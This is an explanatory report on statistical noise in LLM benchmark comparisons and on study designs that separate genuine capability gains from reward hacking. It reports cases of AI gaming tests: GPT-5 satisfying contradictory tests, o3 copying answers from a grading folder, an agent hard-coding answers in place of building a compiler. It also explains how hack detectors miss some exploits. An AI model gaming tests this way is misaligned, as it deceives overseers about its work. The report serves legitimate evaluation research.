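Two equally capable models rarely get the same score on a benchmark. OpenAI's trait-trained model could therefore have beaten the baseline by a few points through luck alone. How likely that is depends on the amount of noise in the comparison, which can come from six sources:

| Source of noise | How it changes a score | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
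| Choice of questions | Another set might suit the model better or worse | Use more questions, and give both models the same ones |
| Sampling of answers | The model answers differently on each attempt | Average several attempts |
| Training run | The same recipe gives a different model with another random seed | Repeat the training |
| Test settings | Prompts, software and hardware affect the answers | Use the same sound set-up for both models |
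| Defective questions | The checker rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones | Audit the questions |
| Choice of benchmarks | Developers may report the tests that went well | Fix the list in advance |

### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose that a model attempts each of n questions once and passes a share p of them. The standard error is the typical distance between this score and the model's true pass rate on questions of the same kind:

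SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and OpenAI's baseline scored 0.715. With one attempt per question, the standard error of that score would be √(0.715 × 0.285 / 198), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, would run from about 65% to 78%. The trait-trained model's standard error would be about 3.0 points.

The gain from one model to the other is noisier than either score because it includes the noise in both. Its standard error is √(3.2² + 3.0²), or 4.4 points. Researchers usually call a gain statistically significant if its z-score, the gain divided by its standard error, is above 1.96. A gain of 4.7 points has a z-score of only about 1.1. Two equally capable models would differ by at least 4.7 points nearly 30% of the time.

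### Repeated attempts and paired comparison

OpenAI's interval for the GPQA Diamond gain, +2.2 to +7.1 points, is much narrower than this. It implies a standard error of about 1.25 and a z-score of about 3.8. Repeated attempts and paired comparison can both narrow an interval.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. With k attempts per question, the standard error becomes

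SE = √((V_questions + V_answers / k) / n)

V_questions measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and V_answers measures how much its answers to the same question vary. Their sum is p(1 − p). If V_questions makes up 60% of the total for OpenAI's baseline, ten attempts per question would lower the standard error from 3.2 points to 2.6. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 2.5, because the test has only 198 questions.

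An evaluator who counts ten attempts at each of 198 questions as 1,980 independent results would get a standard error of only 1.0 point. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which avoid this mistake by grouping related results, such as attempts at the same question. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as unclustered ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing that found typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

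Paired comparison looks at the difference between two models on each question. It reduces data noise because a hard question tends to be hard for both models. Suppose that one model answers 142 of the 198 questions correctly and another answers 151. They disagree on 25 questions, of which the second model wins 17 and loses 8. With w wins and l losses, the standard error of the gain is

SE = √(w + l − (w − l)² / n) / n

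Pairing the models' answers by question lowers the standard error of the difference from 4.4 points to 2.5, because the 173 questions on which the models agree no longer add much noise. The z-score of the 4.5-point gain rises from 1.0 to 1.8.

OpenAI could have obtained such a narrow interval by combining repeated attempts with pairing, or by counting about 12 attempts per question as independent. In the second case, the interval would be too narrow for a claim about science questions in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe the error bars in their charts as standard errors over samples, but do not explain how they calculated the intervals for the capability scores.

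### Noise on small mathematics tests

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much a finished model's score varies when the same test is repeated. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on two school competitions, AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and AMC 2023, which has 40.

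The standard error formula predicts most of this noise. On a 30-question AIME, a model that scores 30% has a standard error of 8.4 points, and one more correct answer raises its score by 3.3 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the noise from sampling answers by about two thirds, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests.

Test settings also affected scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, moved scores by up to 15 points. The same model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, even after averaging over random seeds. When the team compared two evaluation programs, one model scored 26.6 with both, but another scored 22.2 with one and 17.7 with the other. Short limits on response length and missing chat templates lowered scores.

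### Which published gains survived

The team then retested published models under one set-up, with ten runs on each of the small tests and three on the larger ones. These are some of the results for models trained by reinforcement learning:

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
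| FastCuRL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 36.3 | 22.3 → 27.0 | 84.9 → 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 | 64.3 → 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the models trained from the small DeepSeek model, they judged only DeepScaleR's gains robust across benchmarks. FastCuRL also improved, but less clearly on AIME 2025.

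Reinforcement learning produced larger gains when it started from Qwen's base models. However, LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, a difference Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The MATH-500 gains are hard to interpret because Qwen had probably seen those questions in pretraining. Open Reasoner Zero is the most convincing case, since it beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned model on five of the six tests, including AIME 2025.

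### Variation between training runs

Testing a finished model many times does not show how a second model trained by the same recipe would score. To measure that, developers must repeat the training, which is expensive, and published measurements differ widely.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. They estimate the sampling error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points and describe the variation between training runs as roughly twice as large. They withdrew five conclusions they had drawn from smaller differences.

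This was supervised training on example solutions, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The low-scoring model also left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so some of the drop may come from formatting rather than reasoning.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, found much less variation when they used reinforcement learning to train models to program. Across three seeds, the standard deviation on LiveCodeBench was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports 0.6 to 1.0 points for a 35-billion-parameter model that does machine-learning tasks. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports only about 0.3 points, but for an average over 14 benchmarks,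 which smooths out variation on any one of them.

Reinforcement learning is not always this stable. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three models with the same reward and measured effects on behaviour of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant for its own model, but two were positive and one was negative.

Runs can differ far more when the reward is flawed than they do in stable training. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs with a flawed reward, half of which collapsed. If the rewards in OpenAI's baseline were exploitable, measurements from stable training may understate how much that baseline varies.

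Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation. The standard deviation across Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs was 4.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. By the same calculation, the true value could be as high as about 3 points when the estimate from three runs is 0.5. Such a high value is less likely for Zheng and colleagues because they found similarly low variation with three different rewards.

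### The OpenAI gains with training noise included

Jagadeesh and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so their intervals support only the conclusion that this particular trait-trained model scores higher than this particular baseline on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Pro. Training another model the same way might not produce the same gains, depending on how much results vary between runs.

Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe. The comparison involves one run of each recipe, so σ² enters twice:

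z = gain / √(SE² + 2σ²)

If σ is 1 point, z for the GPQA Diamond gain is 4.7 / √(1.25² + 2), or about 2.5. OpenAI has not published σ for these models, so the σ values below are assumptions. The last value is the estimate from the Greek experiment.

| Benchmark | Gain in points | z with σ = 0 | z with σ = 1 | z with σ = 2 | z with σ = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
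| HMMT | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 7.1 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Instruction following | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The GPQA Diamond gain passes the usual significance threshold of 1.96 if σ is below about 1.4 points, and the SWE-bench Pro gain does if σ is below about 2.4 points. Chance is unlikely to explain either gain if OpenAI's training is as stable as that of Zheng and colleagues, but it could explain both if the training varies as much as in the Greek experiment.

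The control with a generic reward is weak evidence that OpenAI's runs are fairly stable. That model was trained separately from the baseline but shared 95% of its data, and it showed no significant improvement on any of ten alignment and health evaluations. Large random differences between runs would probably have produced at least one significant improvement. But the ten evaluations didn't test science or programming, and some may have been too imprecise to detect a difference of two or three points.

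Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs needed to detect a difference Δ at the 5% significance level, with a 90% chance of success:

runs per recipe ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

If σ is 2 points, OpenAI would need about four runs of each recipe to confirm a 4.7-point gain and two to confirm a 7.1-point gain. If σ is 4.4 points, it would need about 19 and 9 runs, respectively. The formula leaves out the benchmark's own noise, so OpenAI would actually need somewhat more runs.

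### Several benchmarks at once

A developer who runs many tests will find some significant results by chance. With four independent benchmarks and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold is about 19%. With 20 benchmarks, it is 64%. Reporting only the best tests, or only the saved version of a model that scored highest, hides how many results the developer had to choose from.

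Jagadeesh and colleagues avoided the more obvious forms of selection. They reported scores from the final training step and said the trait-trained model matched or beat the baseline on every capability benchmark they ran. They corrected their alignment results for multiple comparisons but did not mention doing the same for the four capability scores.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125 for four. The published p-values for GPQA Diamond (0.00016) and SWE-bench Pro (less than one in a billion) are far below that. With an assumed σ of 1 point, GPQA Diamond's p-value rises to about 0.013, just above the threshold. With an assumed σ of 2 points, SWE-bench Pro's rises to about 0.02, also above it. Bonferroni is a strict correction, so these near misses are inconclusive.

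Comparing several models creates the same problem, since six models form 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models on 1,497 questions and concluded that a ranking is reliable only if the analysis pairs results by question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

### Weak baselines

A gain can also look too large because the original model's score was measured too low. Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the original models than those from Qwen's developers or other standard evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below a correctly tested original, so a better prompt or answer extractor would have raised the score more than the training did.

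More questions or attempts would not fix this, because the same mistake lowers the baseline every time. Researchers can check for it by comparing their baseline with published scores for the same model, and by testing the model with the prompt format and temperature its developers recommend.

OpenAI's comparison is less exposed to this problem because both models had received the same amount of reinforcement learning. The models could still respond differently to a particular prompt or limit on response length, and testing both under several reasonable settings would reveal that.

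### Defective test questions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason for abandoning the benchmark in February. The Chinese edition, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), also describes an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions.

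At least 16% of SWE-bench Verified was therefore defective. A model that solved every other problem and failed all of these would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so little room was left for legitimate improvement. A model could score higher by remembering details of the original fix that the tests required but the problem description left out. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

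Tests that reject working solutions usually make a real gain look smaller. If 16% of the problems are impossible to pass, a 10-point improvement on the rest raises the total score by only 8.4 points. But such tests can create a false gain if one model happens to write code in the form they expect.

Tests that accept wrong solutions can inflate scores, but by how much is uncertain. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* compared 14 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests accepted an incorrect patch with 35 whose tests appeared sound. After adjustment for difficulty as rated by programmers, 134 sets of published results averaged 14.1 points higher on the tasks with weak tests (95% confidence interval 11.8 to 16.5).

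That interval is too narrow. It treats the 134 sets of results as separate experiments, but they all cover the same 49 tasks, and the 14 weak tasks come from only two software projects. With so few tasks, a gap of ten points or more could arise because one group of tasks happened to be easier in ways the difficulty ratings didn't capture.

### When a noisy test finds no difference

A statistically insignificant result may mean that there was no effect, or that the test was too noisy to detect one. The trait-trained model gained slightly more on HMMT (4.8 points) than on GPQA Diamond (4.7), but only the GPQA Diamond gain was significant, because the HMMT scores were less precise. Their standard error was about 3.0 points, compared with 1.25 for GPQA Diamond.

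A test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain that is about 2.8 times its standard error. On HMMT, that would require a true gain of about 8.4 points. If the true gain were 4.8 points, OpenAI's test would have produced a significant result only about a third of the time, so it would be a mistake to conclude that trait training helped with science but not with mathematics.

The interval is more informative than whether the result is statistically significant. For instruction following, it runs from −3.5 to +5.9 points, so the data are compatible with a modest loss, no change or a fairly large gain. Showing that a change has no important effect requires an interval narrow enough to exclude important effects, as in Zhang's preregistered comparison of weak and strong tests.

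The experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes close to this standard. They trained two groups of 32-billion-parameter models to write programs. To earn a reward, the first group's programs had to pass only the smaller tests, while the second group's had to pass all the tests, including large ones that slow programs fail. Over three runs each, the two groups scored 61.7% and 61.6% on LiveCodeBench. The scores varied so little between runs that a true difference of more than about one point is unlikely.

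The stricter reward still changed the models' behaviour. On hard problems, programs that exceeded the time or memory limit fell from 17.3% of attempts under the looser reward to 8.7% under the stricter one, while other incorrect programs rose from 37.5% to 49.0%. The stricter reward suppressed the shortcut, but the models did not solve more problems.

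## Experiments that separate real ability from changed exploitation

Repeating OpenAI's two training runs would show whether the trait-trained model's lead is reliable, but not what causes it. To find the cause, researchers have to control separately whether a model can exploit its reward during training and whether it can exploit the benchmark afterwards.

### The two-by-two design

Researchers train one group of models with exploitable rewards and a second group on the same problems, with the same amount of computation, but with the loopholes in the rewards closed. They then test both groups in a standard harness, where exploits can succeed, and in a sealed one that blocks them.

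The sealed scores give the real gain:

real gain = sealed score with repaired rewards − sealed score with exploitable rewards

The gain in the standard harness also includes any change in the passes that models owe to exploits.

The scores below are invented to show how each pattern of results points to a different explanation:

| Exploitable rewards: standard | Exploitable rewards: sealed | Repaired rewards: standard | Repaired rewards: sealed | Likely explanation |
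|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23% | 32% | 30% | The repair raised real ability |
| 30% | 23% | 30% | 30% | Ability rose, but the model lost as many exploited passes |
| 30% | 23% | 23% | 23% | Only exploitation fell |
| 25% | 23% | 32% | 23% | The second model exploits the benchmark more |
| 28% | 26% | 24% | 22% | The repair removed useful rewards |

In the second row, the standard scores are equal even though real ability rose by seven points. The first and fourth rows have the same standard scores, so without the sealed test a developer could not tell improved programming from improved cheating.

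A model may score low on a sealed test because it lacks the skill or because it keeps trying exploits that no longer work. Researchers can tell which by repeating the test with an instruction to solve the problems legitimately. If the score recovers at once, the model already had the skill.

Hiding tests can also remove help that honest models need. When *ImpossibleBench* hid the tests from models repairing software, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but scores on the original tasks fell too. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored those scores, though models could still write code tailored to the tests.

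Better-targeted repairs may avoid this drawback. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grading data and copied the answers from it. Closing off such shortcuts cut the exploit rate by 88% (5.7 percentage points) without lowering task success.

The same benchmark shows why the two training groups must differ only in their rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited 13.9% of the benchmark's tasks, and DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6%. The models share their pretraining, but all their later training differs, so Thaman treats the comparison as observational. It cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the gap in exploitation.

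To apply the design to OpenAI's result, researchers would train the baseline and the trait-trained model twice, once on exploitable tasks and once on repaired ones, and compare their sealed scores. Suppose trait training raised the sealed score by seven points with exploitable rewards but by only one point with repaired rewards. Six of the seven points would then depend on the exploits. If it raised the score by seven points in both cases, reduced hacking would not explain the gain.

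### Testing whether the hack rate carries the effect

An intervention against hacking can raise ability through something other than reduced hacking, such as more careful checking. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect passes through an intermediate variable, here the hack rate during training.

A dose-response experiment can partly test whether exploitation holds back ability. Researchers could put a loophole in 0%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the training tasks and repeat the training several times at each level. If exploitation does hold back ability, scores on sealed tests should fall as the share of tasks with the loophole rises, though perhaps only above a threshold.

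Lyu and colleagues studied tricks that fool model judges by planting each trick in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples used to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Across three sets of examples, each trick appeared once at each rate, so an unusually effective trick could not distort the comparison. They also recorded predictions before training and measured exploitation every ten steps. Higher rates seemed to make models more likely to adopt a trick, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.056) and came from only nine cases. A study of ability would need more runs and a measure of how much real accuracy the models lost.

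Researchers can combine the results of a dose experiment with the intervention's effect on hacking to estimate how much of a gain comes from reduced hacking. Suppose that sealed scores fall by one point for every ten-point rise in the hack rate, and that trait training lowers the hack rate by 20 points and raises sealed scores by seven. Reduced hacking would then explain about two of the seven points. This calculation assumes that scores change linearly with the hack rate and that the exploits in both experiments are equally harmful.

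Researchers can also equalize the two models' hack rates by blocking the exploit for both, or by adjusting how often it succeeds until both use it equally often. Any remaining gain must come from something other than a difference in hack rate. Comparing checkpoints that happen to have the same hack rate is less reliable, because a baseline that rarely hacks may be at an earlier stage of training or may be more capable.

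All of these tests require a record of hacking throughout training. In *Countdown-Code*, two models trained with inoculation prompting used the exploit in nearly every training response but almost never without the prompt, so a test after training would have missed nearly all the hacking. Researchers also need the record to check timing, because if hacking causes two models' abilities to diverge, their hack rates must diverge first.

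Yao and colleagues propose measuring the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the share of hacks among responses that earn more reward than the starting model's response to the same prompt. If this share is higher than the overall hack rate, hacking accounts for a disproportionate part of the improvement in reward. In an experiment with questions about charts, a reward for format alone rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold.

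### Why leaving out hacked attempts misleads

It may seem simpler to compare only the runs or problems without hacking. But models do not hack at random, so this leaves two groups that are no longer comparable. Consider two invented models, each attempting the same 50 easy and 50 hard problems:

| Result | Model that hacks often | Model that hacks rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems solved honestly | 40 | 40 |
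| Hard problems solved honestly | 5 | 10 |
| Hard problems exploited | 25 | 5 |
| Honest solutions, all problems | 45% | 50% |
| Honest solutions, exploited problems left out | 60% | 53% |

The model that rarely hacks solves more problems, but it looks worse when exploited problems are excluded, because excluding them removes half of the hard problems from the other model's score.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. In Lyu and colleagues' training runs, exploitation took hold only on hard problems, but *ImpossibleBench* reports that models cheated more on impossible versions of originally easy tasks. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming its direction.

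Leaving out whole runs causes a similar problem. If half of the baseline runs collapse because of hacking, dropping them leaves only the luckier half to compare with all the models from the new recipe. A fair comparison keeps every run and problem and counts an exploited pass as a failure. This scoring may understate what a model could do without the exploit, so researchers should also rerun the same problems in the sealed harness.

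### Measuring the hack rate with impossible tasks

*ImpossibleBench* measures cheating without a judge. It changes the tests for 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. Some versions change one expected answer, and others require two incompatible answers. For the SWE-bench tasks, it discards any version that the original solution or an empty patch could pass. A pass on the remaining tasks almost certainly means that the model broke its instructions to satisfy the tests.

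GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one answer had been changed, but on only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so the exact rates are less useful now than the size of the difference between the two benchmarks.

The prompt's wording mattered even more. On LiveCodeBench problems with incompatible tests, a strict instruction to stop and report faulty tests cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. Changing the prompt made no statistically significant difference to scores on the original problems. Differences in wording could therefore explain a discrepancy as large as the one between OpenAI's two measurements on impossible coding tasks.

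Impossible tasks show what a model does when honest work cannot succeed, but most training tasks have an honest solution. To find the hack rate on those tasks, researchers need a way to detect exploits.

### Judges and held-out tests

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting exploits on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. The models could read and edit the test files, but the researchers held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. Model judges saw the problem and the final program, and human reviewers checked every solution that any method flagged.

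On problems with clear instructions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors as judges, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers, every judge missed two or three hacks. Only 12 of the 308 solutions in this comparison were hacks, too few to rank the better judges. Reviewers did not check all the unflagged solutions, so there could also be hacks that no method detected.

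Held-out tests were less reliable. Of 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, seven were hacks, three were heuristics that followed a rough pattern without solving the general problem, and four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

The tests also missed three faulty heuristic solutions by Claude, which passed every visible and hidden test because the tests covered too few cases. Some programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so a study that checks only passing solutions will undercount attempts to hack. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are better detectors than tests for problems of this kind.

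Cheating is harder to detect in larger codebases. In *ImpossibleBench*, model judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. One judge accepted a program that gave priority to an outdated setting, even though the task required the opposite, because the model being judged had described this as backward compatibility.

Such errors can distort a comparison between two models. If a judge catches a share s of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, then

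true hack rate = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge flags 10% of attempts as hacks and catches half of all hacks. The true hack rate is 20% if the judge never flags honest attempts, but about 11% if it flags 5% of them. The judge's error rates may also differ between models. An intervention that only made hacks harder to detect would lower the flagged share without lowering the hack rate.

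Audits therefore need to include many unflagged attempts. Thaman hand-checked a random sample of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs from the Reward Hacking Benchmark and found three false alarms and no missed hacks. But with only 50 unflagged runs checked, up to about 6% of all unflagged runs could still be hacks, close to the benchmark's overall exploit rate before the repairs.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests in large programs

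Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied what happens as programs grow. Their 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check the same features in combination. The measure is

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the program. The gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

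In the most extreme case, a coding agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It instead wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it selected programs by their score on the visible tests.

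Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, a program's features worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts did not share the information they needed. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but much of it is closer to over-optimisation or a lack of ability. Adding tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

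The hidden score is therefore a better measure of the final program than the visible score, but the gap between them doesn't measure how often the model hacks. An intervention could narrow the gap by making the model better at designing software, without changing its tendency to cheat.

### Training on the test questions

Even a sealed benchmark may be too similar to the training data to test general ability. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, which appeared at the language-processing conference ACL in 2026, propose a check. They train one model on a benchmark's training questions and another directly on its test questions, then give both the test:

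gap = (score after training on test questions − score after training on training questions) / score after training on test questions

For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap almost vanished under reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Before training | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | Gap with RL | Gap with supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% | 34.58% |
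| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% | 4.66% |
| DeepScaleR mathematics | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% | 36.04% |
| HeadQA, health exams | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% | 32.01% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks cannot separate general progress from adaptation to a familiar kind of question. However, a small gap between training with and without the test questions does not prove that the gain is false. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward may teach a model few specific answers, so practising on the test questions may offer little advantage. The contrast with supervised training is also weaker than it looks, because supervised training lowered the model's scores on MATH and GSM8K even when it used the test questions.

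Other tests support the concern about familiar questions. After training on 2,000 closely related problems, the model gained 7.25 points on the most similar new problems but lost 2.50 points on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the loss is two problems and could be noise. Chen and colleagues did not test programming, so their results don't show whether SWE-bench Pro has the same weakness.

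### What pass@k adds

A real gain can mean that a model has acquired a new ability or that it uses an old one more reliably. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts at a problem are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large k, it has probably made existing ability more reliable.

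*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this measure to argue that reinforcement learning mostly does the latter. Trained models scored higher with a single attempt, but their base models matched or overtook them when both had many attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a supporting theoretical argument that the usual methods have nothing to reinforce if a model never produces a correct answer. It also cites evidence that learning from a stronger model's solutions does raise pass@k.

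One objection to pass@k is that allowing many attempts rewards luck. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows for any problem with a nonzero chance of success. On AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, a model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if its answer is correct and a judge approves its reasoning. But the judges do not seem to check the reasoning closely. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) changed one number in the middle of correct solutions. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. The average difference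 between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a newer one.

The crossovers are also less certain than they appeared. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) retested nine public models under common token limits. Only one crossover passed a statistical test, narrowly, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Token limits had a large effect because base models reached them more often. On the same 1,000 problems, one model showed no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens but a statistically supported one at 32,000.

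Yang then used 1,060 new competition problems and the larger limit. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models gained 7.6 and 11.4 points on a single attempt but fell about two points behind their base model at 128 attempts. The data did not support a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. On average, training improved performance on the hard problems, but on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve, it left the model repeating the same wrong answer. The base model had solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first 105 times and the second not at all.

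Other recent experiments suggest that much of the ability was already present before reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues found 29 school-level problems that a small model seemed to solve only after reinforcement learning, but the original model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write its own solutions but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the single-attempt gain from reinforcement learning.

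The evidence therefore suggests that reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable in these experiments, though some models lost solutions they could previously find. Most of the experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so they do not establish a limit on what larger training runs can achieve. The distinction between greater reliability and new ability also matters less in practice when the original chance of success is tiny. A model that goes from solving a problem once in 10,000 attempts to solving it in half of them is more useful, even if it technically had the ability before.

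Pass@k also needs a sealed harness, because every attempt is another chance to cheat. A model that exploits a problem in 2% of its attempts has about a 73% chance of doing so at least once in 64 attempts. If OpenAI's two models had similar sealed pass@64 scores, the trait training probably made existing skills more reliable. Either reduced hacking or more careful habits could have that effect, so identifying the cause would still require the training experiments.

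### A protocol for reporting a capability gain

Anyone who reports that an intervention against reward hacking has raised ability could follow these steps:

1. Before training, write down the main benchmarks, the smallest gain that would matter and the methods that count as exploits. As NIST recommends, base the last of these on what the test should measure.
2. Train with and without the intervention, on both exploitable and repaired rewards, from the same starting model and with the same computation. Repeat each recipe with enough random seeds to measure run-to-run variance.
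3. Throughout training, log the proxy reward, the hack rate on the training tasks and real accuracy on separate problems.
4. Test every final model in a standard and a sealed harness, with the same prompts and token limits. Check that sealing does not block legitimate work.
5. Keep all runs and problems in the main comparison, and count exploited passes as failures.
6. Have people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged attempts from each model, and report the detector's errors.
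7. Report pass@1 and pass@k in the sealed harness, on problems newer than the training data where possible.
8. Publish the results for each question and run, the prompts, the detection rules and the responses, including results that show no gain.
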